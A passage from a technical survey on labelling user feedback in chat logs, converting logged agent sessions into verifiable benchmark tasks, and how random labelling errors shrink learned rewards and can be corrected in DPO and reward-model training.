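| Hand labels only | 0.347 |
| Hand labels and functions, combined by the method of Fu and colleagues | 0.352 |
| Hand labels and functions, combined by Snorkel | 0.557 |
| Hand labels and functions, combined by majority vote | 0.582 |

The functions clearly helped with rare classes, but estimating their accuracy with the formula removed almost all of that benefit. Overall accuracy was about 91% with or without the functions, so that figure would not have shown the improvement.

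Good functions take skill to write. A law student wrote the functions for Claude9. Zhang and colleagues found that functions written by GPT-4o were less precise than human-written ones, at 62% versus 81% on the bank questions and 26% versus 70% on the Amazon reviews. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) describes a more cautious system that generates many functions and tests most kinds for precision on labelled examples.

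A language model may be more useful as a source of labelling votes than as a writer of rules. Smith and colleagues rewrote existing rules as questions for T0++. For finding married couples, F1 rose from 37.9 with the rules to 62.9 with the questions. The questions did slightly worse than the rules on two spam-detection tasks, but on all three tasks they beat a single direct question such as "Is the following comment spam?" Newer models follow long instructions much better, so a single detailed prompt would probably compete better now.

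### Applications to user feedback

Few researchers have applied labelling functions to user satisfaction, and nobody seems to have published a test of a label model on feedback in WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M.

The most direct application is *Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems* (Choi, Ahmadvand and Agichtein, 2019), which predicted users' satisfaction after each turn of a conversation with an Alexa chatbot, using labelling functions based on the chatbot's state and the user's behaviour. *Quantifying the Effects of Prosody Modulation on User Engagement and Satisfaction* (2020) reused these functions and found that their labels differed from human labels by 1.24 points on average. This is a large error, given that users rated whole conversations about 3.4 on average.

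In *HERALD*, Liang, Liang and Yu (2021) used text patterns and a dialogue-act classifier to find users who had lost interest in a chatbot. A single match was enough to label a message "disengaged". They then estimated how much each training example helped or harmed the resulting classifier, and reversed the labels of the harmful ones instead of using a label model.

The rules for complaints matched only about 2% of messages in each of two datasets. Liang and colleagues report 86% accuracy for the final detector. If this is ordinary accuracy, it is unimpressive, because always answering "engaged" would be right on 82% of the hand-labelled messages in one dataset and 89% in the other. If both classes counted equally, it is a good result, because guessing would score 50%.

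Other systems use similar clues but combine them differently. *A Transformer-Based User Satisfaction Prediction for Proactive Interaction Mechanism in DuerOS* (2022) trains a simple classifier on a few expert-labelled turns, using clues such as negative words in the user's next message, and then applies it to the remaining turns. *TRACE* (2026) multiplies a fixed weight for each sign of dissatisfaction by a confidence score, and passes the conversation on for investigation if the highest result is at least 0.7. Signs with a weight of 0.5 can never reach this threshold, even if several occur together, whereas a label model could add them up.

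*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) suggests another possible labelling function, as it treats an apology from the assistant as a sign that the user's preceding message expressed dissatisfaction. An apology is easy to detect, but it depends on how the assistant interpreted that message. Its errors may therefore overlap with those of a similar model prompted to classify the same message.

### When rules are worth writing

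A developer with a few hundred hand labels can measure a labelling function's accuracy directly, without assuming independent errors or equal error rates. For most feedback projects, it makes more sense to test a detailed prompt on hand-labelled messages than to build a label model, though rules can still be useful alongside the prompt.

Rules take little compute to run, but they can take a lot of work to write. Liang and colleagues' patterns covered 14 signs of disengagement, with an average of about 88 alternatives each, or roughly 1,200 in total. That effort makes sense for a log that grows every day but not for a single sample of 1,000 messages, which a language model could label at little cost. Companies may already have resources they can reuse to write rules. *Snorkel DryBell* (2018) describes how developers at Google built labelling functions from models and databases made for other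 purposes.

Rules are also easy to audit. A developer can read and correct a pattern, look at every message it matched, and get the same result each time it runs. A language model's labels are harder to explain and may change when the provider updates the model.

Rules are easy to update when the definition of feedback changes. If a team decides that "Can you make it longer?" no longer counts as a complaint, it can edit the labelling function and rerun it, whereas with hand labels someone would have to reread the messages. A language model's prompt is just as easy to edit, but rerunning it over the whole log costs more. Rules can also carry over to other languages. Zhang and colleagues translated Chinese and Japanese requests into English and applied existing English rules. A classifier trained only on hand labels needed more than 1,000 of them to match the result.

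Rules may be most useful as a filter before a more expensive labeller, especially for praise. Suppose 10,000 of a million follow-up turns are praise, and a language model finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the other turns. The model would return 9,000 correct labels and 19,800 wrong ones, so its precision would be 31%.

Now suppose a search for words such as "thanks", "great" and "perfect" first selects 30,000 messages, including 9,000 of praise. The other 21,000 are harder to judge because they contain the same words, so assume the model wrongly flags 10% of them. It would return 8,100 correct labels and 2,100 wrong ones, a precision of 79%, after processing only 3% of all messages. It would also miss 900 examples of praise.

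The same approach works badly for complaints, because a filter like Hancock and colleagues' list would discard most of them before they reached the language model.

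## How does a conversation become a task that can be scored?

A label on a follow-up turn applies to a response that a model has already given. To test a different model, a developer needs a task instance that includes the request, its context and a way to score an attempt. The developer must also be able to work out what the user wanted, and the task must not contain the answer or anything private.

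In the conversation about reading a data file, it is clear enough that the user wanted code to load the file into a table, but the file is missing, as it often is from chat logs. A developer could make a substitute that uses semicolons, but would have to guess its other details. Data files in much of Europe separate values with semicolons because the comma is the decimal mark, so the original may have contained numbers like "3,5". Code that reads the substitute correctly might still fail on the original.

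Scoring is straightforward because a program can check the resulting table. The developer has to end the history before the model's semicolon code to avoid leaking the answer. Whether the correction, "it uses semicolons", also leaks the answer depends on the task. It is part of the specification if the task is to write code for a semicolon-separated file, but it gives the answer away if the task is to inspect the file and work out the separator. The file might also contain customers' names, which the developer would have to replace without changing the format.

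### Three ways to score an attempt

*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes two benchmarks from 2024 whose tasks came from chat logs. The first, WildBench, has 1,024 difficult tasks selected from more than a million logs. A language model judges each response against a checklist specific to the task. For the data file, the checklist might cover whether the code uses the right separator, whether it keeps the column names and whether the explanation is clear. The judge checks the same points in every response to a task, but it still has to decide whether each one is met.

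*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapted this method and based the checklists on feedback from WildChat users. The judge, GPT-4, compared two responses at a time and agreed with human annotators on 57.14% of comparisons, nearly as often as the annotators agreed with each other (only 63.27%).

The checklists also made GPT-4 more likely to choose the responses written to suit the users. But this is weak evidence that checklists improve judging, because the same summaries of users' preferences had been used as instructions for writing those responses.

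The second benchmark, Arena-Hard, came from BenchBuilder, an automated process that searches Chatbot Arena and WildChat for hard, open-ended prompts. It has 500 prompts, mostly technical problems. A judge compares the tested model's answer to each prompt with a baseline model's answer, and the score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. For example, Shi and colleagues report a win rate of 15.4% for Phi 3, a small model from Microsoft.

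A win rate only compares models with each other, so if both wrongly wrote code that expected commas, one could still win, perhaps because its explanation was longer. Shi and colleagues point out that model judges tend to favour longer responses and responses they generated themselves. Choosing hard prompts helps separate strong models from weak ones, but it leaves out many of the ordinary requests that fill a log.

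WildBench and Arena-Hard are now more useful as history than as tests of the best models. They score a single reply, whereas many log-based benchmarks from 2026 test agents that edit files and run commands over many steps. Their tasks have also been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on them.

The remaining method is to write a program that checks the result. The program gives the same verdict every time and doesn't need a judge, but it can only check what its author thought to specify.

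### How RealClawBench builds a task

*RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) used programs of this kind to score 281 tasks from real work sessions. In these sessions, employees of one organisation used OpenClaw, an agent that can inspect code, edit files and run commands.

The researchers first use the session's records to recreate the files, software and data formats that the agent had at the start. If a task depended on a private service, they replace the service with a stand-in or drop the task.

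They then rewrite the user's message as an instruction that makes sense on its own. For example, "Do the same for the other one" has to become a request that names both files. The rewrite must keep the same type of task and can't add hints about the solution.

Next they write a verifier, a program that examines the files and printed output the agent leaves behind. It can check that a file exists, has the right structure and contains certain text. They remove tasks that require subjective or aesthetic judgement.

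Agents are run on the draft tasks to find faults, such as a missing file, an instruction that gives away the answer, or a verifier that accepts almost anything. A fault is repaired only if the original session supports the repair; otherwise the task is rejected. People also check every task package for private information.

One published task shows how much a verifier can miss. The agent has to use the Python library Manim to write a script for an educational animation about the chain rule in calculus. The verifier checks that the file exists and compiles, defines at least six of the seven required scenes, and includes Chinese text and a formula. None of the listed checks renders the animation, so a script could pass even if the scenes were unreadable.

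The verifier also requires the script to end with a standard block for running it directly. The instruction printed in the paper doesn't mention this block, so an agent that followed the instruction exactly could fail.

### How 450,766 calls became 281 tasks

| Stage | Number left | Main reason for the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model | 450,766 | |
| Separate sessions | 110,170 | Several calls belonged to one session |
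| Sessions with tools | 76,155 | The agent had no tools available |
| Cleaned sessions | 40,713 | Automatic messages, such as scheduled jobs |
| High-quality pool | 6,995 | Unsuitable length, unclear intent, secrets, duplicates or mere continuations |
| Scorable cases | 5,260 | Failed or unclear sessions with no result to verify |
| Candidate tasks | 414 | Mostly sampling |
| Final tasks | 281 | Rejected in manual review |

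The ratio of 281 to 450,766, about one in 1,600, understates the share of cases that were usable, because the first reduction mainly groups calls into sessions. At later stages, 1,735 cases dropped out because they had no verifiable result, and 133 candidates failed manual review.

The drop from 5,260 scorable cases to 414 candidates is different because Lv and colleagues built tasks from only a sample of those cases. They don't report how many drafts they abandoned at this stage, so the other 4,846 cases may include some failures. If all 5,260 had become candidates and passed review at the same rate as the 414, the log would have yielded about 3,600 tasks, or roughly 9% of the cleaned sessions.

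*EnterpriseClawBench* (2026) used a similar process to turn 5,291 task candidates from an AI startup's workplace sessions into 852 tasks, or about one in six. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the counts start at different points in the process.

Losing failed sessions could make a benchmark too easy. If an agent couldn't complete a request, the session is less likely to contain a result that a developer can turn into a verifier, even though requests that one agent fails would be among the most useful for testing the next.

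### Do the tasks still resemble the log?

Lv and colleagues compared the final tasks with the 76,155 tool-using sessions using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of shares differ. If p and q are a category's shares in the two datasets and m is their average, then, summing over all categories:

JSD = ½ Σ p × log₂(p / m) + ½ Σ q × log₂(q / m)

The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two datasets have no category in common. It was 0.0294 for the type of task, 0.0232 for the number of user turns, 0.0448 for the tools available and 0.0233 for the number of tool calls.

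The researchers conclude from these low values that filtering preserved the observable makeup of the log. But a small divergence can reflect a noticeable change. With only two categories, a shift from 50–50 to 70–30 gives a divergence of 0.030, and a shift to 74–26 gives 0.045. In a sample of 281 with five types of task, chance alone would produce a divergence of only about 0.003. Part of the shift was deliberate, because the researchers gave rare categories a minimum number of tasks.

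The four measures also can't show whether the requests became clearer or easier. The filters removed requests with unclear intent, which could change the tasks' difficulty without changing their type or length.

RealClawBench is still much closer to this log than benchmarks from other sources. Using a different set of categories, Lv and colleagues calculated a divergence from the log of 0.146 for RealClawBench and 0.615 for SWE-bench, a test based on software problems reported on GitHub. The figures were 0.120 and 0.640 against a later period of the log, which supplied none of the 281 tasks.

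Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 14 models, passing 65.8% of the tasks on average over three runs, followed by GPT-5.5 at 65.0%. Each of the two solved 75.1% of the tasks in at least one run. On 34 tasks from the later period, GPT-5.5 passed 71.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 61.8%, but 34 tasks are too few to show which model is better. The published results don't include the stronger models released since, so current agents may score higher.

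### Keeping the request as the user wrote it

Brueckner and colleagues took a random sample of 200 sessions from K-Dense Web, an agent for scientific work, and used each user's first message, word for word and with its attached files, as the task instead of reconstructing one. They dropped 22 sessions that at least one of the nine tested models didn't complete, in some cases because it refused the request. The 178 remaining tasks have no reference answers or verifiers.

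Three language models judged the results on eight dimensions, including scientific accuracy and communication, and gave an overall score from 0 to 10. A score of 8 meant a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits. The judges could open the files each agent had produced, which mattered because 47.9% of the runs left no file.

The judges mostly agreed on how the models ranked but not on how good the work was. The strictest judge considered 22.2% of the runs fully successful, and the most lenient considered 48.9% successful by the same standard. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, 8.04, but it was also one of the judges. It scored Claude Opus 5 about 1.8 points lower than the other two judges did, both of whom ranked Claude Opus 5 first.

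A request can lose some of its context even when its wording is unchanged. K-Dense Web gives its agent access to more than 200 databases and specialized scientific tools, but Brueckner and colleagues tested the models without them. The team also discarded every later user message, so the judges couldn't see whether the user had clarified the request.

### Cutting the conversation before the answer

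*DuMateBench* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of the conversation. Its 200 tasks come from sessions on DuMate, an agent platform with millions of users. For each task, the researchers chose one request and cut the session just before the user first made it. The agent being tested receives the earlier conversation and the files that existed at that point. The researchers merged any refinements from the user's later messages into the instruction.

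They removed everything the original agent did after the cut and barred any requirement that came only from its response. Suppose the semicolon code in the running example also skipped blank lines. Someone writing the task from that code might add "skip blank lines" to the instruction, although the user never asked for it. Without the rule, a benchmark would reward agents for making the same choices as the original agent.

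Where to cut the conversation depends on the request. A task about reading the file would start before the opening message, with the detail about semicolons added to the instruction. A task about plotting would start before "Thanks, now how do I plot it?" and could include the semicolon code, because the user already had it.

Niu and colleagues combine fixed checks, which contribute 30% of the final score, with a model judge, which contributes 70%. About three quarters of the checks test only whether an output exists or contains required content, so the judge has to assess most of the quality.

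The best configuration scored 0.855. It used DuMate's own agent, which came first with all four language models in the study. This is not surprising, because the tasks were collected from DuMate's users, who may have learned to ask for what that agent does well.

### User corrections as scoring criteria

Later messages can be essential for working out what a user wanted. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, built programming tasks from developers' conversations with coding agents. In 87.6% of the tasks, at least one requirement came from a message after the first. For each task, they grouped conversations that served the same goal and wrote one instruction containing every requirement still in force at the end. Each requirement had to come from something the developer wrote or from a proposal by the agent that the developer explicitly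 approved.

To see how much the later messages mattered, the researchers rewrote the instructions for 54 tasks using different amounts of the record. For 20 tasks that each came from a single conversation, the first message alone covered 49% of the requirements and the whole conversation covered 78%. For 34 tasks spread over several conversations, coverage rose from 26% to 75%. The comparison favours the full record, because the researchers also used it to write the list of requirements. Still, many of K-Bench's first messages may leave out much of what the user wanted.

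But a later requirement may not have been part of the original request. For example, a user might think of axis labels only after seeing the plot. Lu and colleagues classified what developers did in later conversations about the same goal. In 36.8% of the classifications the developer added something new, in 27.6% they changed or replaced an earlier requirement, and in 18.4% they clarified one. At least in these longer projects, users often changed the task.

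A developer who uses corrections as criteria therefore has to decide where each one belongs. The table gives one way to do this.

| Later message | What it probably shows | Where to use it |
|---|---|---|
| "No, it uses semicolons" | A fact missing from the request | In the instruction, or in a file the model can inspect |
| "You lost the column names" | A mistake that a careful answer would avoid | In a hidden check |
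| "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" | A new wish, unless the user had already asked for labels | In a later turn or a separate task |
| "Shouldn't it be 36?", when 36 is wrong | A mistaken objection | Nowhere |

Moving a correction into the instruction can make a task too easy. If the instruction warns the model not to lose the column names, the task no longer tests whether the model would have kept them without being told. But hiding a fact that the model can't discover would make the task unfair. If the model can open the file, the instruction could reasonably omit the file's separator and leave it as a hidden check.

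The second risk applies to the checklists that Shi and colleagues built. The model sees the conversation only up to the response that the user disliked, while the judge also sees preferences taken from the user's later complaint. To avoid unusual preferences, Shi and colleagues grouped similar requests and selected examples whose preferences were typical of their group. This makes the criteria easier to anticipate, but a common preference can still be wrong for a particular user.

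Automatic labels could help sort the messages, though they would still need checking. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) distinguishes a correction from a clarification and from a change of direction. It allows only one of these labels per message unless the message clearly has independent parts.

Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, suggest another check, which is to ask a language model to rate how well a task's expected behaviour matches its description. The ratings fell when they swapped expected behaviours between tasks, so a low rating could reveal criteria that don't belong to the request. However, their test used customer-service tasks, and a rating can also be low just because the expected behaviour is described briefly.

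Another solution is to give the agent the requirements in the order a user would. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) compares three versions of each task. In the first, the user gives all the requirements at the start, and in the second, the user adds them in stages. In the third, the user adds them in stages and also reports problems with the code. The starting files, final requirements and checks are the same in all three, so comparing the first two versions shows how the timing of the requirements affects the results, and comparing the last two shows how much the problem reports help the agent.

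A low score on a vague request is hard to interpret unless the same task is also scored with a fuller description. In *ICAE-Bench* (2026), the best model scored 38.2% on vague software requests, even though it could question a simulated user. When it failed, it might have missed a requirement, or discovered the requirement and written bad code. To separate these causes, *ICAE-Bench* repeated the tasks with increasingly complete descriptions.

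*SWE-INTERACT* (2026) splits the complete instruction into 6 to 18 yes-or-no requirements, with weights that add up to 100, and scores both the agent's plan and its code against them at successive stages. If a requirement is in the plan but not in the code, the agent understood it but failed to implement it.

### Matters of taste and errors in judging

Requiring a verifier limits what a benchmark can measure. A developer can easily check whether a program loads a table, but not whether a story is moving or an explanation suits a beginner. Lv and colleagues removed tasks that depended on such judgements, and they acknowledge that their verifiers may also miss poor design, security problems and code that is hard to maintain. Excluding tasks that depend on judgement matters especially for chat logs like WildChat, where creative writing is common.

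Judged tasks can include all of this, but their scores depend on the judge. K-Bench's judges disagreed by a factor of two about how often the work fully succeeded. A judge may also miss that a response fixed the problem the user had complained about.

Giving the judge more evidence brings its judgments closer to people's. Lv and colleagues compared two model judges with human labels on their 281 tasks. The first was shown only the task, the scoring criteria and the agent's final message, so it couldn't check whether the agent had made the changes it described. Its judgments matched the human labels 31.7% of the time. The second was also shown what the agent had done and the results of the verifier's checks, and its judgments matched 81.5% of the time.

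Programs also make scoring mistakes, even though their results are repeatable. Lu and colleagues examined 30 tasks for which a language model had written the tests and they had revised them. The original tests rejected 68.0% of correct solutions from one model and 80.9% from another, often because they checked for details of the original code that the instruction didn't require. The revised tests rejected 34.0% and 48.9%.

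The revised tests also accepted a larger share of incorrect solutions, up from 8.1% to 24.3% for the first model and from 12.5% to 30.0% for the second. Another language model judged which solutions were correct, so its mistakes would affect these rates. Because the researchers chose tasks whose tests had needed revision, the original tests were probably worse than average.

Lu and colleagues' benchmarks require a solution to pass both the tests and a model judge's review of code quality. Among solutions that had passed the tests, the judge rejected 2.1% on tasks from public projects and 12.6% on tasks from one company's own code. Some of these rejections may be errors, but the judge may also have caught violations of the company's conventions that the tests didn't cover. A developer could have people review a sample of such rejections before deciding whether the judge improves the score.

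## What do random labelling errors do to a learned reward?

Developers can't turn most conversations into tasks with a verifier, but they can still train a reward model on users' reactions. Human and model labellers both mislabel some of these reactions, so some responses get the wrong label. The harm from a mistake depends on how the developer uses the label.

### From mislabelled messages to mislabelled responses

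In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' test, Mixtral often put feedback in the wrong category but never confused praise with complaints. These errors are harmless if the developer only wants to know whether a response was good or bad. They matter if the developer pairs the answers before and after a rephrasing as two attempts at the same request, because the user may not have rephrased anything.

Mislabelling a change of topic as a complaint is a more serious error. If the labelling model flags "Now how do I plot it?", the semicolon code gets a bad mark although nothing was wrong with it. Such a mark will sometimes be right by luck, since users also move on after poor answers. At the precision of 0.43 measured for Mixtral, 57 of every 100 flagged messages are false alarms. If 60% of the responses before those false alarms were acceptable, about 34 of the 100 responses in the "bad" set are acceptable.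 The number would be higher if some of the genuine complaints were about acceptable responses.

If the developer trains only on responses that drew clear feedback, a missed complaint just makes the training set smaller. But if the developer counts silence as approval, the response is mislabelled as good.

A false alarm produces a preference pair in arbitrary order, so about half of these pairs are reversed. If 57% of the pairs come from false alarms, about 28% of all pairs would be reversed.

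### How random errors shrink a reward

Random label noise means that the chance of an error depends at most on the true label. Let r₁ be the chance that a good response gets marked bad, and r₀ the chance that a bad one gets marked good. If a certain kind of response is good with probability p, the chance that it gets marked good is:

p × (1 − r₁) + (1 − p) × r₀ = r₀ + (1 − r₀ − r₁) × p

Gupta and Joshi (2026) use the same formula in *Checking the Checkers*, their survey of 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards. The factor 1 − r₀ − r₁ is known as Youden's index, or J. If J is positive, a better kind of response still gets more good marks than a worse one, so their order stays the same. If J is zero, the marks contain no information, and if J is negative, the order reverses.

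Suppose r₀ is 0.1 and r₁ is 0.3, so J is 0.6. If one kind of response is good 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, they get good marks 46% and 34% of the time, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.20 to 0.12. The number of examples needed to detect a gap grows roughly with the inverse of its square, so the developer needs about 1 / 0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as much data to detect the same difference.

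More data doesn't correct the scores themselves. In this example, a response that is good half the time is marked good only 40% of the time, and a developer who keeps responses with a predicted score above 0.5 is requiring them to be good more than two thirds of the time. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) derived this shift and showed that a developer can undo it by weighting the two kinds of mistake differently during training. With these error rates, rejecting a response marked good should have a weight of 0.6, and accepting one marked bad a weight of 0.4. Methods that only compare responses to the same request don't have this problem, because r₀ raises all of their scores equally.

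### Estimating the error rates from an audit

The 34% calculated above is the share of the "bad" set that is acceptable. It can be very different from r₁, which is the share of acceptable responses that end up in the "bad" set.

In the audit example from earlier, a model flagged 200,000 of a million follow-up turns, 86,000 of them correctly, and missed another 64,000 cases of feedback. To keep things simple, suppose that all the feedback consists of justified complaints. As before, 60% of the wrongly flagged responses are acceptable. Among the 736,000 responses that drew no complaint and no flag, suppose 90% are acceptable. If the developer counts silence as approval, the marks look like this:

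| Response | Marked bad | Marked good |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 68,400 | 662,400 |
| Poor | 131,600 | 137,600 |

Here r₁ is 9%, but r₀ is 51%, which gives a J of about 0.40. The developer would need about 6.4 times as much data as with error-free marks. More than half of the poor responses marked good (73,600 of 137,600) never received a complaint, so even a perfect labelling model would not correct those errors.

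The result depends heavily on how many silent users were satisfied. If only 60% of the unflagged responses without a complaint were acceptable, r₀ would be 73% and J would fall to 0.13. An audit that checks only whether messages contain feedback can't show which case holds, so someone also has to assess a sample of the responses.

### The same effect in preference pairs

If labelling errors reverse preference pairs at random, a single error rate ε, the share of pairs in the wrong order, is enough to describe the errors. If people prefer one response with probability P, that response is marked as preferred in the data with probability ε + (1 − 2ε) × P.

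Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward margin of 2 means that the higher-reward response is preferred 88% of the time. If random labelling errors reverse 20% of the pairs, the rate in the data falls to 73%, and the reward model learns a margin of about 1. The table gives the results for other margins.

| True margin | True preference | Preference in the data | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 0.30 |
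| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 1.32 |

Labelling errors shrink large margins the most. When 20% of labels are wrong, the better response wins at most 80% of the comparisons, so no learned margin can exceed 1.39, however bad the worse response is. The reward model would score a disastrous answer only slightly lower than a clearly inferior one.

If every margin shrank by half, a developer could compensate fairly easily. Training usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so halving all the rewards has the same effect as doubling the penalty, and the developer could undo it by halving the penalty. But adjusting the penalty can't restore lost differences among large margins.

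You can't tell from the data alone which correction to make. A 73% preference could come from a margin of 2 with 20% of pairs reversed, or from a margin of 1 with no errors. Some disagreement is normal when two responses are close in quality, and the Bradley–Terry model already allows for it.

This makes published estimates of noise hard to interpret. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, a program that looks for doubtful labels, on five public datasets. Cleanlab flagged 3.6% of HelpSteer, 39.0% of HH-RLHF (conversations in which annotators chose the more helpful or less harmful response) and 47.8% of SHP. If 47.8% of SHP's labels were reversed at random, the dataset would be almost useless. Cleanlab probably flags many close decisions as errors.

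### Correcting the loss

Natarajan and colleagues also found a way to remove the effect of random errors on average, if the developer knows both r₀ and r₁. A loss is the number that training tries to reduce, and it is high when a model's prediction disagrees with the label. Their method replaces the usual loss with a combination of the loss for the given label and the loss for the opposite one. For a response marked good, the corrected loss is:

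((1 − r₀) × loss if good − r₁ × loss if bad) / (1 − r₀ − r₁)

For a response marked bad, r₀ and r₁ swap places, as do the two losses. With r₀ at 0.1 and r₁ at 0.3, a response marked good contributes 1.5 times the "good" loss minus 0.5 times the "bad" loss. On average, the subtraction cancels the contribution of wrong labels. Natarajan and colleagues assumed in their proofs that the rates were known, but in their experiments they chose them by cross-validation, trying several values and comparing the results on held-out data. On an artificial dataset, their methods were more than 88% accurate with 40% of labels corrupted.

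Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, applied the idea to preference pairs. If L is the ordinary DPO loss for a pair, their loss is:

((1 − ε) × L for the pair as labelled − ε × L for the pair reversed) / (1 − 2ε)

The method needs only the error rate ε, which must be below 0.5. When ε is 0.2, it multiplies the loss for the labelled order by 1.33 and subtracts a third of the loss for the reversed order. In the example with a true margin of 2, this raises the learned margin from 1 to 2.

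An older method, conservative DPO, adds the loss for the reversed order instead of subtracting it. This stops the model from becoming too confident about any one pair, but it shrinks the margin a second time, from about 1 to 0.56. It may still help when there is little data, because robust DPO's unbiased loss is correct only on average, and on a reversed pair it pushes the model in the wrong direction harder than ordinary DPO would. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that robust DPO needs about 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO needs on clean pairs, which is 2.8 times as much when 20% of pairs are reversed and 25 times as much when 40% are.

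The researchers tested robust DPO on GPT-2 Large, which had to complete film reviews in a positive tone. A separate sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and the researchers reversed the preference labels on 40% of the 10,000 training pairs. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.88 with DPO, 0.83 with conservative DPO and 0.99 with robust DPO, which matched DPO trained on clean data. When they trained a reward model first and then used it to train GPT-2, the corrected loss raised the average from 0.78 to 0.94. This is an easy test, since one obvious quality determines the reward and the researchers knew exactly how many pairs they had reversed.

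The gains were smaller on conversations. With an assumed ε of 0.1, robust DPO improved Llama-2-7B's win rate by 51.2% over its starting point, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO.

### Leaving out doubtful labels

Another approach is to find the labels that are probably wrong and train without them. Pan and colleagues do this with optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two sets of items with the smallest total mismatch. They match the labelled responses to the reward model's current predictions. The mismatch is small if the two responses have similar meanings and the label is close to the prediction.

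Pan and colleagues use a form of optimal transport that matches only a chosen share of the data, whereas ordinary optimal transport has to match all of it. They train the reward model on those matches. If a response is marked bad but the model gives similar responses high scores, matching it carries a large penalty, so the method tends to leave it out. They repeat the process as the model's predictions change.

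The developer needs a rough estimate of the total share of wrong labels, but doesn't need to know r₀ and r₁ separately. The best share to keep was close to one minus the noise rate, so about 80% if a fifth of the labels were wrong. The method also assumes that correct labels are more consistent among similar responses than wrong ones, so a correct complaint about an unusual fault could look like an error.

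Pan and colleagues flipped labels in three relatively clean datasets and compared 15 methods with ordinary training. On HelpSteer, their method reduced the average squared error from 0.083 to 0.063. The next-best method reached 0.066, and a standard correction based on estimated error rates reached 0.080. They then used the reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing the ordinarily trained reward model with theirs raised Qwen's score from 0.727 to 0.745 on one set of safety tests and from 0.217 to 0.268 on another.

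These experiments used an existing reward model to represent the responses and trained only a small network on top of it. Other preference data had therefore already shaped the representation, which may have made wrong labels easier to spot than they would be for a developer who starts from a chat log.

A reward model can also help revise the labels it is trained on. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, using labels for individual steps in mathematical solutions. The original labels came from an automatic method that judges a step by whether a model can reach the right answer from it, so the method can reward a wrong step that the model later corrects. The researchers first used a language model to find such corrections. They then trained a reward model, replaced any label that differed greatly from its prediction, and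 repeated the process.

The average F1 for recognising correct and incorrect steps rose from 30.4 to 44.3 after the first stage and to 57.4 after the second. The method doesn't require estimates of the error rates, but its second stage relies on the reward model being right more often than the labels it overrules, which is risky to assume when a large share of the labels are wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead estimates, for each pair, the chance that its label was reversed, because errors may depend on content.

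### What happens when researchers corrupt preferences on purpose?

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) found that reward models seemed robust when fewer than 30% to 40% of preferences were reversed. Wu's experiment suggests that this robustness depends on the measure used. Wu took 160,800 training pairs from HH-RLHF, reversed between 0% and 50% of them at random, and trained two models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion).

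Reversing 10% of pairs lowered DeBERTa's accuracy at choosing the preferred response in 8,552 untouched test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. With 30% reversed, accuracy was still above 61%. But the average margin between preferred and rejected responses fell much faster. According to Wu's fitted curves, it halved when 16% of pairs were reversed for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. These results roughly match the formula above, which predicts that small margins should halve at 25% and larger ones a little earlier.

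Accuracy is insensitive to random errors because it depends only on which response has the higher score. A developer who monitors only accuracy could therefore miss a large loss of signal. Wu also found that DeBERTa relied more on length as the labels got worse. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. When random errors cause a model to learn less about quality, its scores can depend more on a simple pattern, so its mistakes are not necessarily random.

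Wu tested the effect on the final output by having a model generate 64 responses to each of 200 requests and using each reward model to choose the best. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the chosen responses. With half the training pairs reversed, the chosen responses were no better than random ones, although the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as the number of responses increased. Quality was measured only with the original-label model, so that model's faults also affect the comparison.

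*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports results for DPO and two variants designed to handle doubtful pairs. The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on the same kind of conversations and measured how often the model ranked the preferred response higher.

| Pairs reversed at random | DPO | Dr. DPO | GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 65.4% | 65.6% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 64.2% | 64.9% |
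| 30% | 58.5% | 62.7% | 62.8% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 58.8% | 59.8% |

DPO's score barely fell with up to 20% added errors, but it had little room to fall, since guessing would score 50%. The variants did better at every error rate, by about 3 points with no added errors and 2 to 3 points with 40%, so much of their advantage probably doesn't come from resisting the added errors. They may, however, have been handling errors already in the original dataset.

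Noise percentages aren't always comparable. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) made half of the training labels arbitrary, and accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. An arbitrary choice between two responses is right half the time, so this reversed only about a quarter of the labels, and the result isn't directly comparable with Wu's at 50%, which looks much worse. When all the labels were arbitrary, accuracy was 53.2%, close to chance.

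### Is noisy data destructive?

Researchers disagree most about noise in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is usually applied to mathematics and programming. A model writes several answers to each question, and a program checks them against a reference answer or a set of tests. Training then favours the answers that scored above the group's average.

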